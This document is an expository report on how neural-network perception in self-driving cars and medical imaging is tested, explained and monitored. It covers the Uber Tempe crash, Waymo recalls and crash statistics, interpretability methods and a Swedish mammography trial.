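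Wrong labels can hide a group of pedestrians that the detector often misses, even from someone looking for it. The people who draw boxes on street images tend to overlook the same pedestrians as the detector, such as someone in dark clothes between two parked cars. Suppose they overlook 5 pedestrians in 1,000, and the detector misses half of those and one in 1,000 of the others. The test counts only pedestrians with boxes, so it measures a miss rate of one in 1,000, while the true rate is 3.5 in 1,000. Wrong labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. If one box in 1,000 surrounds a litter bin, a perfect detector will appear to miss one pedestrian in 1,000. Staged scenes avoid both problems, because the testers know where they placed every dummy.

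### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* is part of that investigation. Fortune (2019) reported from the investigation that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in that time.

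While the safety driver watched a video, the software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle and then changed the label repeatedly. It made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary in an AI newsletter, it also restarted its tracking with every change of label, so it did not detect that Herzberg was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around a stationary obstacle. Moments later it recognised a moving bicycle on a collision course. Uber's engineers had added "action suppression" to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that this feature then delayed any planned braking for one second.

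A test that counted missed objects could have recorded this encounter as a success, because the system detected something where Herzberg was. The software then mishandled that detection, which is one reason to measure errors by their consequences, as Oboril and colleagues propose.

More representative testing would very probably have found the fault. People often cross away from crosswalks, and Streetsblog USA notes that pedestrians had used that section of road before, although the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away. Uber could have staged such a crossing on a test track. Fortune reported that the company later told investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is a useful test of the repair, but it covers only one crossing, and the engineers already knew what had happened in it.

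Someone could also have found the fault by reading the design. A comment in the System Safety mailing list thread *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* argues that an ordinary search for hazards would have shown that the object categories were inappropriate. Engineers had written the rules for categories, tracking and braking by hand, so an assessor could have inspected them without a mechanistic explanation of any neural network. The investigators found that Uber's test programme lacked a formal safety plan, which makes it less surprising that nobody found the fault.

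### School buses and a software update

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began to stop for such buses and then drive past them. Waymo's cars had already passed 100 million miles in July and were driving about two million more each week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation in October.

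The earlier record did not protect against this fault because the fault was new. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The software already had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes caused a car waiting for a school bus to treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

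At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 17 million miles between mid-September and mid-November and received roughly one citation per 1.4 million miles. Few of those miles involved a stopped school bus, so the rate per encounter was much higher. If the cars encountered one every 10,000 miles, they met about 1,700 in that period and received a citation at one in 140. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

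Testing could have caught this fault before the release. At one failure in 140 encounters, about 420 simulated encounters would have given a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The simulation would have to reproduce the movements that led to the car's error and continue after the car had stopped, since a test that ended there would record a success. Waymo would also have to repeat the encounters for every release, because a change to one function had altered the behaviour of another, unmodified function.

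Fixing the problem still required understanding its cause. A rise in the number of illegal passes alerted Waymo's engineers, and by tracing the decision they found the conflict between waiting and keeping out of the way. They then changed the software so that waiting took priority. In its request, NHTSA also asks for a brief explanation of the decisions behind each possible violation, with additional perception and planning data where video is not enough. Such an explanation provides far less detail than a mechanistic account of a network, but more than a failure rate.

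### After the repair

Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. When it announced the recall in December, it said the fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service around schools in Texas, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations continued, and by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). Any Atlanta violations before the August release must have had a different cause.

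One of the later violations involved a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports these preliminary findings and adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. A complete explanation of the car's neural networks would not have predicted the worker's mistake. Waymo could have measured how often its remote staff answer such questions wrongly by showing them recorded scenes with known answers.

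In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car receives a citation only if somebody records the violation, as cameras on the buses did in Austin.

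Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the company's earlier defense, a statement to an Austin television station that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if that is correct, it is an average over all of Waymo's driving and can't show whether the cars are safe around school buses, which they encounter in only a tiny part of that driving. Koopman objects that the company kept operating near schools after at least two attempts to fix the problem had failed.

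### Many cars failing on one day

Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 show how a rare condition can affect many cars at once. On 19 April, five cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a motorway ramp and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Because the cars ran the same software and may have met the same layout of cones, the seven entries in one day are closer to one failure repeated seven times than to seven independent failures. They would barely change a failure rate averaged over a year's driving.

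The other recall followed a single event on 20 April, when an empty car detected flood water on a 40 mph road and slowed down, but still drove into it. The detector had worked, so a lower miss rate would not have prevented this. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It also restricted motorway driving after the construction-zone incidents, and resumed it in late June once a software update was available.

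Narrowing the operating domain in this way protects people before anyone understands the fault. A company can do this because weather forecasts and road closures let it predict where the dangerous condition will occur. A company whose detector missed people in grey coats could not keep its cars away from them, and would have to repair the detector or take the cars off the road.

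## What present methods can explain about a vision model

To repair a detector that misses people in grey coats, engineers first have to find out what it responds to. For years their usual tool was the heatmap. The simplest kind shows how much the "pedestrian" score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Researchers developed many variants, often guided by whether the highlighted area looked sensible.

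### Why heatmaps lost favour

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such heatmaps depend on the network. They replaced a trained network's settings with random numbers, layer by layer, until it could recognise nothing. A heatmap that explained the original network should have changed completely. The simple heatmaps did change, and so did those from GradCAM, a popular variant that works from one of the network's last layers. The heatmaps from two other variants, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same throughout.

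Another experiment trained a network on images with shuffled labels. A network can memorise such labels, but it learns nothing that helps with new images. When the network was shown a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to read it. Some of these methods seem mainly to trace outlines, since an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training, produced strikingly similar pictures.

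A person comparing heatmaps by eye can easily miss such a failure. With two further variants, the random settings scrambled which pixels counted for the output and which counted against it, but the heatmaps still showed the shape of the bird in the test image. Passing the tests shows only that GradCAM's heatmaps depend on the network, not that they identify the cause of an output.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, extended the criticism to medicine. They argued that, in decisions about individual patients, the methods then available were unlikely to earn doctors' trust, provide transparency or reduce bias. A more recent review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still finds post-hoc explanations unstable, only partly faithful to the model and insufficiently tested in clinics.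 For self-driving cars, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, add that a heatmap shows where a model focuses but not what it has learned to represent. A heatmap also highlights only the most prominent of the many things that affect a driving decision.

### Splitting internal vectors into features

Newer methods examine the network's internal numbers. Many current vision networks divide an image into small patches and compute a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each patch. Anyone with access to the network can print these vectors, but a single number usually has no clear meaning. The network represents more features than a vector has numbers, so it spreads each feature over many numbers and uses each number for many features, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

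Sparse dictionary learning is an attempt to undo the mixing. An algorithm processes vectors from many images and finds a set of recurring directions, so that each vector is approximately a sum of a few of them:

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

Here z is the vector for one patch, each d is a direction, and each x is the strength of that direction in the patch. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and the method is called sparse because nearly all the strengths are zero. Ideally each direction stands for one visual feature. For a patch that shows a pedestrian's shoulder, the sum might be 1.2 times "rounded edge" plus 0.8 times "orange" plus 0.5 times "daylight". An engineer could remove the "orange" term to test for the fault in Koopman's orange-shirt detector.

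The algorithm doesn't name the directions it finds, so researchers usually name each one by looking at the image patches in which it is strongest. The name describes what is in the image when the direction is active, but the network may not use the direction. To check, they have to change the direction's strength, run the rest of the network and see whether the output changes.

Researchers often find the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild the vectors from a few active features. Barez and colleagues list several known problems with this method. Some features never become active, some duplicate others, one concept can split across several features, and retraining the autoencoder can produce a different set of features.

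### A network that finds runways

Valentin and colleagues used sparse dictionary learning for the aircraft check described earlier, which requires a network's output to depend mostly on the runway and not on incidental details such as haze. Their network receives an image of a runway and estimates the positions of its four corners, from which other software can calculate the aircraft's position. These estimates have to be precise because the runway may be less than ten pixels wide from several kilometres away, and an error of more than two pixels can throw the calculated position off by hundreds of metres.

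The images came from a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio and two satellite map services. The researchers fitted a dictionary of 512 directions to about 237,000 internal vectors from 47,472 test images, representing each vector as a sum of eight directions. These sums reproduced more than 90 percent of the variation in the vectors.

They then measured how often each direction was active in each source. Runway edges appear in all four sources, while a simulator's artificial textures appear in only one. The researchers ranked the directions by how much their activity varied between sources, and labelled the half that varied least "content" and the other half "style". The sample patches they show fit these labels, with content directions most active on runway markings, the edge of the tarmac and the horizon, and style directions most active on textures and rendering errors.

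The output's reliance on each direction was measured by multiplying the weight that the network's final stage gives the direction, how often the direction is active, and how strong it is when active. Content directions accounted for 82 percent of the total.

That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the researchers split the directions at the median, so half of them count as content in any network, even one that has learned little except textures. The measure may also favour content automatically, since it gives more weight to directions that are often active, and those may be the ones that vary least between sources. The researchers did not test whether switching directions off moves the estimated corners, and they leave that for future work.

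The comparison between two versions of the network is a bigger problem. One was trained on a large collection of general images before it was trained on runways, while the other started from random weights.

| | Trained on general images first | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on content directions | 82 percent | 80 percent |
| Median error in corner position | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
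| Mean error in corner position | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |

Reliance on content varied by four or five percentage points between training runs, so a two-point difference is too small to be meaningful. The version trained from scratch made errors about 70 percent larger, but an assessor could not have told from the reliance figures alone which version to put in an aircraft.

Valentin and colleagues also built a runtime monitor from the same dictionary. It checks 34 of the 512 directions, adds up the weights of the active ones, and rejects the image if the total is too low. An algorithm chose the 34 for how well they separated images with a runway from images without one, and 78 percent of them were content directions. The monitor reached an AUROC (called AUC in the medical examples) of 0.96, which means that a randomly chosen image with a runway has a 96 percent chance of scoring higher than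 a randomly chosen image without one.

Error rates depend on where the operator sets the threshold, so an AUROC alone does not determine them. If the scores for images with and without a runway follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that makes the two error rates equal would reject about 11 percent of the images with a runway and accept about 11 percent of those without. Errors tend to repeat on successive frames, so combining several images would reduce them less than it might seem.

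The test was also easy. The researchers made the images without a runway by cropping the original pictures so that all four runway corners fell outside the frame. The result shows that the monitor usually detects when an image contains no runway. It is more dangerous when cloud hides part of the runway and the network puts the corners in the wrong place, but the study does not measure how many such errors the monitor would catch. A regulator therefore cannot use either the 82 percent or the 0.96 to work out how many landings in a million would go wrong.

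### Finding irrelevant cues automatically

Naming 512 directions by hand is feasible, but a large network can have many thousands of neurons. Dreyer and colleagues' tool, SemanticLens, automates the naming. For each neuron, it collects the image patches that activate the neuron most strongly. It passes these patches to a second network, trained to match images with captions, and compares the output with a list of words. An engineer can type "watermark" and get the neurons that respond to watermarks. The method also works on dictionary directions.

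They tried it on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Some of the neurons that mattered for "ox" responded to curved horns or short, rough fur, as they should. Others responded to carts, and a few matched none of the words on the list. The patches for these few showed palm trees, Indian people and watermarks, which often appear with oxen in the training photographs.

The researchers then used an image generator to make pictures that contained the misleading cues but no ox. A single cue had little effect, but when a picture showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, "ox" was among the network's five most likely labels more than half the time. In all 26 other categories they examined, the network also relied on neurons for irrelevant or background features, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver".

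Durán and Jongsma object that an opaque explainer only moves the problem of trust to a second program. Work by Dreyer and colleagues partly answers this objection. They used an opaque network to suggest a fault, but confirmed the fault by showing pictures to the original network. Anyone who doubts the explanation can repeat that test.

They also examined a network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. Neurons for reddened skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and a neuron for rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma. A patient with a melanoma under irritated skin could therefore get a falsely reassuring result. Studies had already reported plasters and rulers as misleading cues in such images, so the researchers knew what to search for, and the palm trees are better evidence that inspection can reveal previously unknown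 cues.

Knowing which neurons were responsible did not make the fault easy to remove. The researchers disabled 40 of the 512 neurons in one of the network's last layers, but a reddish tint still cut accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20 percent. Retraining worked much better. They removed training images that contained the misleading features, then added artificial plasters, rulers and red tints to other images at random, so that these features no longer predicted the diagnosis. The explanation was useful for deciding what to change in the training data.

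### Self-driving and robot models

Some newer driving models go directly from camera images to a planned path. They have no separate list of detected pedestrians for engineers to check, which makes it more important to know what happens inside them. Several groups applied sparse dictionaries to such models in 2026.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that plans from one front camera. Groups of features that tended to be active together predicted the intended direction (left, right or straight) with 98.3 percent accuracy, which is less impressive because the model receives that direction as an input. The researchers therefore measured how much of the variation in the features came from the camera image. The image accounted for 14 percent by itself and another 19 percent in combination with the other inputs. The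 remaining two-thirds came from the intended direction and the car's recent motion.

The researchers also edited images, for example by turning a green light red, and recorded which features changed. If the model uses those features to brake for red lights, strengthening them directly should also make it brake. The effect had the expected sign in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. A feature's response to a red light is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that feature to stop. The tests used recorded drives, so the model's choices could not affect what happened next.

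Motzkus and Bernhard looked for features that influenced a model's errors. They report that suppressing some of these features improved the model's scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights, without retraining. This is stronger evidence than a plausible name for a feature, because it tests how the features affect driving. Average scores could still improve even if the change made driving worse in some scenes.

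Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, examined three models that both predict how a street scene will develop and plan a path. They compared features with labels for cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights in about 300 images, but did not try to locate pedestrians. They prevented simulated collisions in two scenes by changing selected features, but they had chosen both scenes from the data they used to develop the method.

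Their measurements also show how much a dictionary can leave out. On one of two data sets, their method reproduced 67 percent of the variation in the models' internal vectors, slightly more than any alternative they tried. For changes from one moment to the next, the figure was only 46 percent. The missing part may be irrelevant to the driving, but nobody can assume that. If the model's response to a rare kind of pedestrian is in the missing third, an engineer could inspect every feature in the dictionary and not find it.

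Research on robot arms has gone further in testing whether features control behaviour. The models that control these arms take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". In simulation, activating the "fast" neurons moved the arm 28 percent further on average than activating the "slow" ones. The researchers avoided sparse autoencoders because these need large amounts of data, which is scarce in robotics, and give results that vary with the data set.

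Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used sparse autoencoders and a strict rule for naming features. They counted a name such as "gripper closing next" as valid only if it was correct at least 90 percent of the time the feature was active, in attempts not used to choose the name. They then held features at a high value while the robot moved. In one model, the arm moved as the name predicted in at least 92 percent of steps for 12 of 14 kinds of movement, compared with at most 25 percent before. In another model, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction, so an engineer who relied on the name to correct that robot would have made its error worse.

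A monitor using the same features raised an alarm when their activity differed from their activity in successful attempts. On one model in simulation, it caught 99 percent of failures and raised a false alarm in 3 percent of successful attempts. A monitor that used the raw vectors, with no named features, caught 95 percent of failures and raised a false alarm in 6 percent of successful attempts. On a second model, also in simulation, the two monitors did about equally well.

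Results on a physical robot were much weaker. The AUROC was 0.70 for placing a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and with so few attempts neither figure was clearly better than guessing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to the recordings, which showed little of each failure because the operator stopped the attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. A variant they had chosen in advance did better, catching 8 of 11 failures on the stove task with one false alarm.

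The monitor also describes what went wrong, for example that the robot decided to close its gripper before it registered the bowl as near. For one simulated model, these descriptions gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a mechanical rule that used the same record. Ahmed and colleagues say their list of concepts did not cover enough stages of each task to distinguish the failure types. A longer list might help, but about two in three descriptions for this model were wrong, so most repairs based on them would currently address the wrong problem.

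Another open question is whether the features in such models are general. Ahmed and colleagues report that Aiden Swann and co-authors found at most one feature in ten to be general in the robot models they studied. The rest responded only to a narrow set of scenes or attempts. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how Swann's team built its dictionary, and their own features kept their meaning on a task that was not in the dictionary's training data. This matters for a car because a feature that responds to pedestrians only on the streets in the training data would not help in a new city.

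### Using explanations together with a failure rate

The best-supported use of these methods is to find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test, as Dreyer and colleagues did with the palm trees. This could greatly reduce the testing needed when the trigger is rare. Suppose a detector misses everyone who carries a surfboard, and one pedestrian in 100,000 carries one. A random test needs 300,000 encounters for a 95 percent chance of including at least one such person. An engineer who discovers a surfboard feature that lowers the pedestrian score can stage the scene in an afternoon. But a method that names features from existing images can't reveal a trigger that none of those images contains. Nor is there yet a good comparison between these methods and simply altering the input images.

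Explanations could also help a company decide where to concentrate its tests, and here a wrong explanation does limited harm. Suppose engineers believe the detector struggles with unusual clothing, which is rare on real streets. They include such clothing in half of their simulated encounters and correct the estimate with the weights described earlier. If they are right, they need far fewer runs than they would with random simulation. If they are wrong and the misses occur in ordinary encounters, they need about twice as many runs as random simulation for the same precision, but the estimate is still sound. None of the studies above measured such a saving.

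Using an explanation to justify an assessor's confidence before road testing begins is much riskier, because a wrong explanation would then replace tests instead of redirecting them. The runway study offers no evidence that bad networks usually fail the inspection. To show that at most 5 percent of them pass, researchers would need to train 60 networks with deliberate faults and see all of them fail. Those faults would also have to resemble the accidental ones that matter on the road.

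Monitoring a system in use has worked in simulation and on cropped runway images, but there is little evidence from physical machines. Even at the best simulated result, with false alarms on 3 percent of journeys, a fleet of 1,000 taxis each making 20 journeys a day would make 600 needless stops a day. An alarm can work without an explanation, as the monitor that used raw vectors shows. Named features are mainly useful afterwards, when engineers have to decide what to repair.

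Pedestrians are a harder case for this kind of monitor than runways. A runway should always be ahead on a landing approach, so the absence of runway features is a warning, but on a street the absence of pedestrian features usually means that nobody is there. The orange-shirt detector may process a person in a grey coat the same way it processes an empty road, in which case a monitor that reads only the detector's internal vectors would not raise an alarm.

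## What the records of deployed systems show

Robotaxis and breast-screening software both depend on neural networks that nobody can fully explain, and both have been in use long enough for researchers to measure their results. The robotaxi figures come from Waymo because most other operators do not disclose how many miles their cars drive (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026). Without the mileage, nobody outside a company can calculate its crash rate.

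### Deciding what counts as a crash

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report almost any physical contact to NHTSA, while human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported. Counting every contact would have put Waymo's rate at 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate.

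Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They always counted crashes that set off an airbag, but usually excluded those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They counted "maybe" as "yes" to avoid understating the robotaxis' crash rate.

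The comparison with human drivers included 64 of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymos. Over 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06. Allowing for chance, the true difference is between 60 and 75 percent.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement in setting aside 308 crashes. They would have had to be wrong about 139 of these for Waymo to be as bad as human drivers, which is hard to believe, though a smaller error is possible. Teoh and colleagues consider their count cautious because, across all companies, the reports mention police involvement in only 68 percent of the "yes" crashes and 42 percent of the "maybe" ones. But the reports also mention it in 16 percent of the much larger "no" group, which brings the total to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If the same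 shares apply to Waymo's driverless cars, their rate of such crashes was about 1.7 per million miles, 59 percent below the human rate.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76 percent |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35 percent |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71 percent |
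| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3 percent |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68 percent |

The Austin figure is almost meaningless because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes. One fewer crash would have changed Waymo's result from 3 percent worse than human drivers to 48 percent better. The San Francisco comparison may be unfair to Waymo because its cars drove mainly in the city itself, while the human rate covers a wider region that includes Oakland. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies over which crashes are reportable may also explain the smaller difference.

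Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and had 85 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes and 81 percent fewer crashes that injured someone. The study included too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to show how the two compare there. Waymo's cars had one crash with a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about four, and three with cyclists, where human drivers would have had two or three.

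Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash account by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. Their study appeared 18 months after the last crash it covered, and it included less than a fifth of the miles Waymo had driven by then. They want companies to report their miles by month and place so that researchers can calculate crash rates directly. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but considers the present data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

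### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93. Seven is few enough for chance to matter, but the reduction is still at least 85 percent if the expected number is right. At 25 miles per hour, seven crashes is about one every 1.6 million hours. The taxi company's safety case assumed a similar rate of one collision with a pedestrian every 2 million hours.

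The expected numbers are the weakest part of the calculation. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo raises the human rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. That correction is sensible but large. With the institute's human rates adjusted only for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is just under 70 percent instead of 82.

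In September, Waymo (2026) used the same data to claim that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The data show 841 fewer crashes. One crash can injure several people, but 841 is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and it depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. With the institute's rates, it would be about 400.

Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, raised a different objection, telling Northeastern Global News (2025) that Waymo's cars drive in heavily restricted areas and had only recently begun using motorways, where many people die. Both comparisons also leave out human driving on motorways, so they are fair for ordinary streets but provide no evidence about motorways.

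Critics also consider the average human driver too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it doesn't make a fleet safe. Waymo compares its software with an attentive, sober driver in tests before release. Nobody records how many miles people drive while attentive and sober, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers. These records therefore can't show whether the cars meet the new UN standard of a competent and careful driver.

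Waymo's record is evidence only about Waymo's cars. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* criticises the writer David Zipper for casting doubt on robotaxis in general when cities have to decide about Waymo in particular. The distinction is fair, but it also means a new company can't use Waymo's figures to show that its own cars are safe.

### Deaths

Human drivers in the institute's study were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a two-car crash counts once for each car. At that rate, Waymo's first 50 million miles would have included about one fatal crash. There were none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

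At the human rate, six fatal crashes would be expected over 271 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in at least two by then. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes one, in which the Waymo was waiting at a red light. In the other, in September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit the motorcycle, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in either, but the human rate also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

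With two fatal crashes, the 95 percent upper bound is 2.3 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. With one, it would have been 1.7. Whether Waymo's record passes the test therefore depends on a single crash that it probably could not have prevented, and Waymo considers its mileage too low to judge deaths. To pass with two fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 286 million miles, and with three, about 352 million. It will soon pass the lower figure, but another death may come first. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

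The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58. Deaths probably fell as well, though perhaps not by as much.

### The whole car and its perception

None of these rates measures how well the cars' perception systems work. In *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Jergler, 2026), Teoh says that Waymos don't get drunk or distracted and, as far as the institute knows, don't speed. For those reasons, a car could crash less often than human drivers do even if its detector were worse than human eyes.

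Many of the crashes also have little to do with perception. The Waymo was stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, and they thought it might have been the main contributor in only 10. Three of the 45 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI examined happened when a passenger opened a door into someone's path.

Some perception errors never appear in crash figures. If the detector misses a cyclist who then swerves out of the way, there is no crash to report. The school-bus failures hardly affected Waymo's crash rate. False alarms might have caused some of the rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and have fallen by only 48 percent. Cars that brake for things that aren't there would produce this pattern, but so would human drivers who follow too closely.

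The formula by Oboril and colleagues links crash rates to miss rates, but only the company has the logs needed to estimate how often its cars are in situations where a miss would cause a crash.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence from medicine is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, whose final results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups. In one group, the standard two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the rest. Radiologists still decided whom to recall for further tests.

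| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and in the interim results radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do. The clinics got these results without an explanation of how the network arrived at its scores, which is how London thinks medicine should work.

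Cancers diagnosed between screenings matter most, because they include the ones that screening missed and those that grow fastest. They were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the additional cancers found at screening would probably have turned up at the next one, and some might never have harmed anyone. The share of cancers found at screening was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, but any harmless cancers would have contributed to that increase even though finding them doesn't help the women who have them.

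Because the women were assigned to the two groups at random, even these modest differences are informative. Researchers comparing crash rates, by contrast, can only adjust for what they have measured. Of Waymo's crashes, 48 percent happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. But 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of the human drivers'. Teoh and colleagues did not know how many miles were driven on slow roads or in the dark, so they could not correct for these differences. Nearly half of the Waymos that crashed also had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure.

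The crash comparison is convincing mainly because the difference is so large. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, unmeasured differences would have to make the miles they drive about three times as safe as the miles people drive. The Swedish result needed randomisation because AI raised the share of cancers found by only a tenth.

A trial also measures the effect of adopting the software in a clinic, which a crash rate per mile doesn't do for robotaxis in a city. Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic could cancel the benefit. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent before crashes rose overall. This is the wrong calculation, because the effect depends on what the robotaxis replace. With 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, they reduce injuries if they replace at least one mile of human driving for every 5.6 miles they drive,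 including empty miles. A Waymo trip that replaces a walk could add crashes. A ride-hailing company with both robotaxis and human-driven cars could find out more by randomly assigning passengers to them, though it would still have to ask how those passengers would otherwise have travelled.

The trial shares a limit with the crash data because it measured radiologists and software together. If the software gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist could still find it. That radiologist acted as a kind of runtime monitor, though not an independent one, because a low score can make a person look less carefully. The 80.5 percent therefore doesn't show what would happen if a clinic let the software dismiss low-risk examinations by itself.

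### Starting without a record

Waymo could not have used any of these crash rates to justify its first driverless journey. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions of the kind that drivers normally report to police in its first million driverless miles. Two crashes in a million miles give an upper bound on the crash rate of 6.3 per million miles, well above the 4.06 that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers.

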